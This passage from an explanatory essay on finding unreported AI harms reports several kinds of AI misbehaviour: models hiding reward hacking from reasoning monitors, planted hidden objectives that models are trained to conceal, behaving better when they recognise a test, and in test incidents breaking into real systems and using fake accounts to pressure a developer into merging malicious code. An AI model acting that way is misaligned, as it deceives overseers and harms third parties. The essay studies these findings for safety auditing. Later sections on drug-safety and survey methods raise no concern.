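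How much the model's behaviour changed depends on what these percentages are shares of. Suppose they are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, and that both figures cover the same amount of work. For every 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, the numbers would be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 888 | 346 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 198 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 544 |

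In that case the model improved, but by 46% rather than 61%, and the shortcuts it didn't mention in its reasoning rose by 77%. If the percentages are shares of all tasks, the unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled. On either reading, the visible measure improved but missed more misbehaviour than before.

The earlier complaints example showed the same effect with invented numbers. In the table, for every 100 shortcuts that disappear from the model's reasoning, the number of unmentioned shortcuts rises by about 16.

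If discussing a shortcut lowers the score, training will favour reasoning that leaves it out, just as the robot's training favoured a hand in front of the camera. So the incident doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything. Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it had some way of detecting them besides the written reasoning, and a developer without one would have recorded a 61% improvement.

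### Audits of planted objectives

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it not to reveal that objective. Four teams of auditors then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. In another exercise that year, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read replies could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

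Human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, which could be run repeatedly. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. In each attempt, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts on every model with each set of tools.

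| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated stress tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushed the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

More access sometimes made investigators less effective. When the researchers pushed models toward honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and investigators wasted time on these false reports. Investigators with the stress-test summaries questioned the models roughly a third as often as those without them, and missed behaviours they would normally have found.

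How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the investigator's tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The rate fell to 22% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that use a model's internal activity raised success from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training.

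Some behaviours were easy to find because they showed in ordinary replies. One was a secret aim of making users emotionally attached, which is close to what people fear from companion chatbots. An audit therefore doesn't need to follow users for a year to detect that a model tries to create attachment, although it can't show whether the attempts work. A model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else was much harder to catch. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, but with the right tool the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

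These rates help to show how much a clean audit should reduce suspicion. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and then they find nothing. If their method would have found one 58% of the time, they should lower their estimate to about 4.5%. If it would have found one 22% of the time, they should lower it only to 8%. Even these reductions are too large, because they assume that the auditors would recognise the right answer. The investigator in AuditBench made ten guesses, which a program marked against the known answer. An auditor of a real model would have no known answer to check the guesses against.

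It is also unclear how closely planted objectives resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse and so harder to find. Their main results also come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. But the investigator was a small model on a limited budget, and a better one might find more.

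MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that another technique, Diff Mining, found more than a third of planted biases without guidance on where to look. That is useful for a first search, but it missed most of the biases.

### When a model recognises the test

Audits also assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) checked whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models from each of the major companies did better than older ones.

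Part of the models' apparent ability to tell tests from real use could be an artefact. All the models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude as more like real use, so mixing transcripts from different companies distorts the scores, and Li and colleagues had to correct for this. They also asked the models directly whether a transcript came from a test, which shows that a model can recognise a test when asked but not that it would raise the possibility unprompted.

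Some models mention unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% over its training. These mentions give only a minimum estimate of how often a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of any of the six models in the study.

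Recognising a test is harmless if it doesn't change the model's behaviour, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. On Anthropic's existing tests, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers then weakened the model's internal signs of recognising a test with a steering vector, the technique used in the trial of warm and cold chatbots, and the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate without recognition could be higher, because the vector only partly removed recognition, or lower, if altering the model's activity caused some of the misbehaviour.

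*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made covert behaviour more common, and introducing reasoning about being tested made it less common. Because the experiment changed the reasoning itself, it is better evidence that such reasoning affects covert behaviour than a correlation would be.

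But the effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues compared how often 25 models complied with requests in two settings in 2025, and found a gap of more than 1% in only five of them. Knecht and colleagues found that when models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. So if a model recognizes a test, there is reason to doubt its good result, but this doesn't show that it would have behaved badly otherwise.

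Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse, because the model may assume that nothing it does in a simulation matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An attack reveals less about a model's intentions when the model has good reason to think the target is fake than when it knows the target is real.

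In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because the models were better trained or because they recognised the test. Either would lower the count of bad actions, so the count alone cannot show which explanation is right.

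Researchers can try to make tests more realistic. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test transcripts with records of its staff using a coding assistant for their daily work, which helps to separate signs of a test in the environment from signs in the task itself. Better design can remove the signs in the environment, but those in the task may be unavoidable. For example, suddenly being given control of a power station is good evidence of a test, however realistic the controls are.

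Replaying past user conversations avoids some of this artificiality. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research round-up, describes work in which such replays measured misbehaviour more accurately. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do anything catastrophic, so these realistic tests are the least likely to include the situations that matter most.

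Another option is to check how easily a model can recognise tests. The developers of a model called Beam compared how often it mentioned being tested during safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests of whether users could talk it out of its safeguards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that when a model doesn't mention being tested, this is no evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. The comparison can therefore reveal that a test is badly disguised, but can't confirm that the model failed to recognise it.

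### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity offers a second source of evidence when its actions and writing can mislead. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team found it difficult to explain neural networks completely and has shifted toward safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is the concern, mentioned earlier, that written reasoning will reveal less and less.

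Translating internal activity into text has been more successful. The tool that found Claude Opus 4.6 recognizing tests without saying so consists of two copies of the model it examines. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, so a description that leaves out important information scores badly.

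This process doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They also used other methods to check their main findings on Opus 4.6. AI investigators given the tool did better than those without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned, which matters because outside auditors seldom get access to training data.

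This result is more encouraging than AuditBench's, which found that tools of this general kind helped little. The two studies used different tools and different target models, so their results don't contradict each other. AuditBench also shows that investigators can have a clue without understanding it. One of its models cheated on programming tests, and a tool correctly detected internal activity related to competitive programming, but the investigators kept asking generic questions and missed the cheating.

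Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in its products, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They are still useful as a second check, because something a model leaves out of its written reasoning may still be present in its internal activity. Developers would probably lose some of that advantage if they trained models to produce reassuring internal readings, for the same reason that Google's penalty made written reasoning less informative.

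### The case that the risk is low

Developers have to combine all this evidence to judge whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It bases this on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how the current models were trained, and their alignment test results.

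Several lines of evidence are much stronger than one if they fail independently. Suppose two checks would each miss a concealed fault 30% of the time. Both would miss it 9% of the time if their failures were unrelated, but still 30% of the time if they failed in the same cases, such as when the model recognises a test. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken more than one of its arguments at once.

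Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the adequacy of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the *Risk Report* "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

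METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. If the risk is low because current models have limited capabilities, the next model could be capable enough to do more harm and to hide it better, which would weaken the evidence.

Access also let METR see examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they kept all their conclusions.

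### Visible cheating as a warning sign

Hidden faults would be less worrying if visible ones revealed them. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published work on models that learned to cheat in coding exercises by passing the tests without solving the problems. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the models also began to reason about harmful goals, fake good behaviour and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained them to do this. A fault that is easy to see in code had developed alongside others that are much harder to see.

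Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. They measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations, such as one where an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where a model never learned to.

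In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) studied cheating in a puzzle where researchers can check separately whether a program passes its tests and whether its answer is mathematically correct. If as little as 1% of the examples a model first learned from contained cheating, the cheating came back during later training by trial and error, which also spread it to other kinds of tasks.

This favors learning from clear feedback, because it suggests that cheating on code and deceiving people can share a cause. If they do, closing the loopholes in the coding exercises could also prevent faults that the developer would never have seen.

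Cheating doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour, however. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. It still cheated, but it largely avoided the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny got the same result, with scores close to those of models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues also repeated the original experiment, but found no measurable benefit from this instruction in their models. The amount of visible cheating is a poor measure of hidden misbehaviour, because two models that cheat equally often can differ greatly in how much they misbehave in other ways.

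Jose and Stastny then tried to make the change last without an instruction. Before the coding exercises, they trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The models seemed to accept this. They spoke well of cheating, defended the idea in debates and approved of their own cheating. Yet after the exercises, they misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. All four runs with the documents scored worse than all five without them, which would happen by chance about once in 126 times.

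This matters for tests of deception even though it involves no concealment. The models passed a thorough set of checks on what they appeared to believe, but these did not predict how later training would change them. A developer could therefore get honest answers from a model and still be wrong about the next version.

### Much studied, seldom seen in use

Ordinary use gives even less feedback about deception than about dependence, but researchers have still paid attention to deception. The survey by Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on people's relationships with AI, while testing whether models have hidden objectives or recognize that they are being tested has become a field of its own. Developers cover deception too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model, has sections on deliberate underperformance and on cheating. Harms that are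 hard to see can evidently attract attention if people think the stakes are high enough, and it probably helps that deception is quicker to study than dependence.

Evidence from customers' everyday use is much scarcer. The incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems all happened during tests. Even in those tests, Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

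That is fairly strong evidence that the material Anthropic searched contained few other break-ins of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about deception, because a model can tell its user something false without contacting any outside system, so the first pass could have skipped the conversation.

Laboratory tests can miss harmful behaviours too, because they cover only those that someone thought to plant. A planted objective gives a clear score, so researchers can quickly learn which tools find it. AuditBench does this for 14 behaviours.

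## Methods for finding harms that nobody reports

Drug regulators have long known that they hear about only some side effects. Researchers have measured how many go unreported, and some now search for side effects rather than waiting for reports. Aviation regulators instead made it safer for people to admit their mistakes. AI developers could adopt methods from both fields, although differences between chatbots and drugs make some of them harder to use.

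### Side effects that doctors don't report

To find out how often doctors report side effects, researchers count the side effects thoroughly in one place, then check how many reached the authorities. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Among 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

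These figures imply recording probabilities of 0.06 and 0.15, which are much closer together than the invented ones for deleted files and lost friendships. But the figures only cover side effects that researchers could find by examining patients carefully, so they leave out harms that nobody recognised as side effects.

A newer estimate shows how uneven reporting can be. In *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues (2026) searched health records in the Valencia region of Spain for cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, that occurred in the six weeks after vaccination.

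| | Adenovirus vaccines | mRNA vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in health records | 18 | 51 |
| Cases reported | 11 | 8 |
| Share reported | 61% | 16% |
| Cases per million doses, from health records | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| Cases per million doses, from reports | 9.6 | 0.9 |

The disorder was 2.8 times as common after an adenovirus vaccine according to the health records, but 11 times as common according to the reports. The reports pointed to the right vaccine but greatly exaggerated the difference. Doctors may have been more willing to report the disorder after adenovirus vaccines because regulators had already listed it as a possible side effect. Both figures include some people who would have developed the disorder without a vaccine, so neither measures only the harm that the vaccines caused.

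Requiring reports by law doesn't necessarily fix under-reporting. Canada has required hospitals to report serious adverse events since December 2019. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* (Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) examined 500 randomly chosen patient records from a Quebec heart and lung hospital, half of them from before 2020. The researchers found 302 serious events in the records and no evidence that anyone had reported any of them.

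The hospital's register listed 76 reports from about 32,000 stays in the two years after the law took effect. At the rate in the sample, those stays would have included about 21,000 serious events, so staff reported roughly one in 270. This probably understates the reporting rate, because the study counted bad events in patients on medication without showing that the drugs had caused them.

Voluntary reports also come from an unusual set of patients. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) compared a year of German reports with cases that trained staff had recorded in four emergency departments. The median age was 61 in the reports and 73 in the emergency departments. New drugs and drugs in the news appeared often in the reports, while the emergency staff more often suspected drugs that act on the brain.

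### A rare cancer and a common heart attack

Between 1940 and 1971, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. In the late 1960s, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst treated several young women in Boston for vaginal cancer, which his hospital had never recorded in a woman under 50 before 1966. In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971), Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer matched each of eight patients with four women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed the mothers of all the women and found that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES.

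Eight cases were enough to link the cancer to DES because the cancer was so unusual, but it was a small part of the harm. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, while 33% had infertility, compared with 15% of unexposed women. If DES caused that difference, it caused about 180 cases of infertility for every case of the cancer. A doctor treating an infertile woman had little reason to suspect a drug her mother took decades earlier. Researchers measured this harm by following exposed and unexposed women for many years.

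Delusions about a chatbot are like the cancer, because a psychiatrist who sees three such patients in a year will probably remember them. Lost friendships are more like the infertility, because clinicians are less likely to notice a pattern.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, which were already common among the older people who took it. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that in June 2000, a year after the drug's approval, the US regulator received results from a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on an older painkiller, naproxen. The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib only in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes in patients taking it than in those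 taking a placebo. By then, more than 80 million people had taken the drug.

People noticed the difference between rofecoxib and naproxen but misread it. The first trial had no group without a painkiller, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused harm or naproxen gave protection. A trial that compares only a warm chatbot with a cold one has the same weakness.

### Searching records instead of waiting

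*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British family doctors' records to test how early rofecoxib's cardiovascular harms could have been detected. It compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure with similar users who hadn't. Current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped taking the drug more than six months earlier. This method would have given a statistically clear warning after three years of sales.

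They also compared each patient with the same patient at earlier times. Patients had taken rofecoxib in 42% of the three-month periods just before the event, but in only 29% of earlier periods. This gave a clear warning after two years. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of traits that don't change, such as sex or genes, but it can mislead when use is growing. If people use chatbots more every month, the months before any event, even a broken leg, will include more chatbot use than earlier months. The method also suits sudden events better than gradual changes, such as a friendship that fades over a year.

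Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew which drug and which harm to look for, but a regulator in 2001 would have had to check thousands of combinations of drug and harm and decide which warnings to believe.

Population figures can also raise suspicion of a harm that nobody has linked to individual users. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals were 18.5% higher while rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, were both on sale. An unusual peak disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. Other changes over the same years could have contributed, so this is weak evidence by itself. National surveys of loneliness could give similar warnings about chatbots, but chatbots spread gradually and nobody is likely to withdraw them all at once.

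Some hospitals could already search their records for unreported drug reactions. Four Swiss hospitals used to send the national regulator about 18 reports a year of hospitalizations linked to drug reactions. In *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026) used diagnosis codes to pick out likely cases from about 23,500 admissions, checked 814 of them and reported 200. But the codes exist only because a doctor had already blamed a drug, so the search could not find reactions that doctors had missed.

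Finding unrecognised cases requires testing people who haven't complained. *Myocarditis and pericarditis recovery following smallpox vaccine 2002–2016* gives the rate of heart inflammation after the vaccine as about 14 per 100,000 people based on voluntary reports, and between 78 and 346 per 100,000 in studies that monitored people with heart tests. Some of the extra cases were probably too mild for anyone to notice, so the true rate of serious inflammation may have been closer to the lower figures.

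### Near misses in aviation

Aviation also learns from accidents that almost happened. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator. A pilot who misheard an altitude and flew too close to another plane can report it in confidence. NASA removes names before it shares the report, and the regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. Pilots probably find NASA easier to trust because it can't punish them.

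This system improves disclosure. It doesn't measure how often near misses happen, because pilots still decide what to report. But a single report can reveal a confusing instruction that the regulator can then change for everyone.

Staff at AI companies could use something similar. An engineer might see an AI agent try to delete a log and fail because it lacked permission, or a tester might have a bad feeling about an update that the company releases anyway. Neither case would normally appear in an incident database. An outside body that promised confidentiality could collect these cases from several companies and look for patterns.

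In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), Jessica Dai, Raji and colleagues propose letting the public submit reports about a particular AI system. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. The proposal is based on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, which investigates when reports exceed the number expected by chance. They worry that relying on social media, where OpenAI heard about GPT-4o's flattery, reveals only problems that can go viral.

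A public reporting system would probably catch some faults that nobody had thought to test for. But it relies on people noticing that something went wrong, as a pilot does when two planes nearly collide. It wouldn't help much with the man and his companion chatbot, because he may never notice that he has stopped calling a friend.

### Where chatbots differ from drugs

A drug stays the same for years, so researchers could combine records on rofecoxib from 1999 to 2004. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in less than a year, so a study of its users over that period would have combined data from several versions of the model.

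Drug researchers can also use prescriptions to estimate how many people take a drug. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the public rarely knows how many people use a particular AI system or how many conversations they have. Companies have these figures, so the obstacle is partly their choice not to publish them.

The biggest difference is whether the outcome is already recorded. Doctors diagnose heart attacks and hospitals record them, whether or not anyone suspects a drug, so drug safety researchers who moved beyond reports could search existing records. Anyone studying dependence on AI has to create those records, because no institution keeps track of lost friendships.

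Drugs also don't react to being watched, as AI models sometimes do when they recognise a test.

Chatbots are easier to study than drugs in some ways. A chatbot's logs record every word the user saw, whereas a prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the pills. AI companies also routinely assign users to different versions at random, which drug companies can do only in a trial.

### Reading conversations at random

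A developer can read a random sample of conversations to estimate how common a harm is among all users, including those who didn't notice it. Reading only conversations with complaints would miss users who were harmed but didn't complain.

Simple random sampling is inefficient for rare harms. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion, reviewers would have to read about 39,000 conversations to find 30 cases. They can save effort by reading a larger share of the suspicious conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. For example, if a filter for complaints or bad moods flags 50,000 of a developer's million conversations, reviewers might read 500 flagged conversations and 500 others.

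| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Read by reviewers | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful | 50 | 10 |
| Estimated harmful in total | 5,000 | 19,000 |

Flagged conversations are five times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, but almost four fifths of the harm is in unflagged conversations. The estimate of 19,000 is based on only 10 cases, so the true number could be from about 9,000 to 35,000. Even so, the sample is good evidence that the filter misses most of the harm.

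To find dependence, it is better to sample users than conversations. Someone who has ten conversations a day is ten times as likely to appear in a sample of conversations as someone who has one.

Random sampling doesn't require anyone to complain, but reviewers still have to recognise the harm. If they can't tell when a model is deceiving its user, they will overlook deception in a random sample too.

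### Estimating the cases that everyone missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, *capture–recapture*, also works with lists of cases. Suppose one source lists 60 cases of a harm, another lists 40, and 12 cases are on both lists. The second source found 12 of the first source's 60 cases, or 20%. If it found 20% of all cases, its own 40 cases imply a total of

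$$N = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

Together the sources found $60 + 40 - 12 = 88$ different cases, so they missed 112. With only 12 cases in common, the total could plausibly be from about 140 to 300, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that getting onto one list doesn't affect a case's chance of getting onto the other. Incident databases violate this because they draw on the same news stories, which increases their overlap and makes the estimate too low. If independent sources would have shared only 6 cases, the correct estimate would be 400 instead of 200. Two sources that cover mostly different cases, such as an English database and a Chinese one, would rarely overlap, so the estimate would be too high. With three or more sources, analysts can estimate some of these links between lists.

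Each case also needs some chance of appearing in the databases. If neither would ever list a lost friendship, we can't estimate the number of lost friendships by comparing them. A better pair might be psychiatrists' case notes and a company's review of its logs, because a patient can appear in one but not the other. But someone would have to match patients across the two, and matching errors would change the estimate.

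Planting faults tests the people or tools doing the search more directly. Suppose a developer hides 50 known faults among the conversations its reviewers read, and they catch 30, or 60%. They also find 90 natural faults. If they catch natural faults at the same rate, there are $90 / 0.6 = 150$ in total, and they missed 60.

Natural faults could easily be harder to catch than planted ones. If the 90 natural faults that reviewers found are only 30% of the total, there are 300 faults and 210 remain undetected. In the hidden-objective audits, success rates ranged from 51% to 22% depending on the kind of planting. With the same 90 finds, those two rates would imply totals of about 176 and 409 faults. It is therefore best to plant several kinds of fault and report a range.

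Planting faults to test reviewers is useful even when the reviewers do badly. If they miss most of the obvious planted faults, their failure to report other faults is very weak evidence that none exist, even if natural faults differ from planted ones.

### Correcting for people who don't answer

Survey researchers have to account for people who don't respond. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 chatbot users whether they have lost touch with a friend. She offers a randomly chosen half of them £5 to answer and the other half £50.

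| Payment | Asked | Answered | Said yes | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 500 | 200 | 32 | 16% |
| £50 | 500 | 400 | 88 | 22% |

The two groups should be alike because she assigned the payments at random. The higher payment brought in about 200 extra people who were reluctant to answer, and about 56 of them (28%) had lost touch with a friend. Reluctant people therefore seem to be worse off, and the users who still didn't answer may be even worse off.

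The economist James Heckman developed a *selection model* that uses this kind of information. It estimates how the outcome is related to willingness to answer, then extends the relation to people who never answered. In a simple version, the average among those who answer is

$$\mu + c\lambda$$

Here $\mu$ is the true average for everyone, $c$ measures how strongly the outcome is related to willingness to answer, and $\lambda$ depends only on the response rate. If willingness follows a bell curve, $\lambda$ is about 0.97 when 40% answer, 0.35 when 80% answer and zero when everyone does. The survey therefore gives two equations:

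$$16 = \mu + 0.97c \qquad 22 = \mu + 0.35c$$

Solving them gives a true rate of about 25%, compared with 20% among all 600 people who answered.

The model requires something that changes whether people answer but doesn't change the outcome or what they say about it. Random payments are a good choice, though someone paid £50 might exaggerate to please the researcher. The model also depends on the last fifth of users continuing the pattern. If the most lonely users won't answer at any price, the 25% estimate is too low.

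Charles Manski's *worst-case bounds* avoid that assumption. In the £50 group, 88 of 500 people said they had lost touch with a friend, and 100 didn't answer. If none of those 100 had lost touch with a friend, the true rate is 17.6%. If all of them had, it is 37.6%. The same calculation for the £5 group gives a range from 6.4% to 66.4%, so the higher payment narrowed the range from 60 percentage points to 20. These ranges ignore the ordinary error from surveying only 500 people.

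Srivastava and Sah suggest applying bounds like these to incident databases, but these databases capture such a small share of cases that the bounds would be very wide for most harms. Worst-case bounds are useful mainly when most of the people surveyed answer.

### Following people over time

To find harms that develop slowly, researchers can survey the same people for a year or more. Ideally, they would also offer a randomly chosen half of the participants a free chatbot subscription at the start and offer the rest one later. They can't stop the second group from using chatbots in the meantime, but if more of the first group use the product, a difference between the groups is evidence of its effects.

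A registry is a list of people with a particular exposure or illness. The cancer that Herbst found has a worldwide registry, and psychiatrists could start one for delusions involving chatbots. A registry collects enough rare cases for researchers to compare, but they can't tell how common the cases are unless they also know how many people used the chatbot.

Researchers should also survey people who don't use chatbots, to estimate how many users would have lost touch with friends anyway. Users' friends and partners can report things that users haven't noticed. For example, a lonely man's friend probably knows how long it has been since he last called.

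| Method | Harm it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of logs | Diffuse harm that shows in a conversation | Reviewers must recognise the harm |
| Capture–recapture | Acute harm that several sources could record | The sources often share information |
| Planted faults | Hidden harm, including deception | Natural faults may be harder to find |
| Long panel with random access | Delayed and diffuse harm, including dependence | Expensive, and the product may change |
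| Registry | Rare, distinctive harm, even if delayed | No rate without data on use |
| Survey of non-users | Diffuse harm, and harm to other people | People may not know the cause |

Selection models and worst-case bounds can help with missing answers in surveys and panels. They do little to detect deception, because a deceived user who answers every question may still give the wrong answer.

### A study of dependence on a companion chatbot

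A study of the lonely man's problem could recruit adults who want to try a companion chatbot but haven't used one in the past six months. It would start with new users because the one-year study of Character.AI enrolled people who might already have lost friends. The researchers would exclude anyone in a mental health crisis and offer them help.

Half the participants, chosen at random, would get a free subscription immediately, and the rest would get one after 18 months. Some of the second group would use another companion chatbot in the meantime, so the researchers would record everyone's use but compare the groups as originally assigned. They would also survey similar people with no interest in companion chatbots to see how friendships change in general, although this couldn't replace the random comparison.

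The study would last 18 months. If friendships take as long to lapse as assumed earlier, about 78% of the friendships that early use will eventually end would have lapsed by then.

At the start of the study, each participant would list up to ten friends they had seen in the past two months. The main outcome would be whether the participant had lost touch with at least a third of these friends by the end. The researchers would ask about each friend by name, because people may not notice that their social life has shrunk. With permission, the researchers would also ask one of the friends.

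Dependence requires persistent reliance as well as lost friendships, so the researchers would ask participants whether they had tried to cut down and failed. After a year, they would ask users to stop for a week, because the UK trial suggested that attachment may be hard to see until someone is about to lose access.

Suppose 20% of people lose touch with that many friends without a companion chatbot, and 28% do with one. If 70% of one study group and 20% of the other use a chatbot, the difference between the groups would be only 4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to finish the study. With 15% dropout, they would need to recruit about 4,250 people in total.

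The study would need a plan for dropout, because missing answers could make it impossible to tell whether the chatbot helps or harms people. If the groups differ by 4 points among people who finish, and 15% of each group drops out, the worst-case bounds run from 12 points in the chatbot's favour to 18 points against it. The researchers would therefore pay people for answering surveys whether or not they used the chatbot, and vary the final payment at random to help correct for differences between people who finish and people who drop out. They would also choose 200 dropouts at random and try much harder to reach them, by phone or through a contact the person had named. If they reached nearly all 200, they would have a good estimate for the other dropouts.

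An independent board would check the results after 6 and 12 months. It would stop the study early if suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions were clearly more common in the group with early access. The statistical standard for stopping would be much stricter than the usual 5%, because repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. The board wouldn't stop the study just because friendships hadn't declined at six months, since harm to friendships takes longer to appear. Anyone in danger would get help immediately, regardless of the group results.

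The study would still miss children, very rare harms and the effects of a decade of use. If the company replaced the model halfway through, the random comparison would remain fair, but its result would apply to the mixture of versions that participants had used.

### Costs and objections

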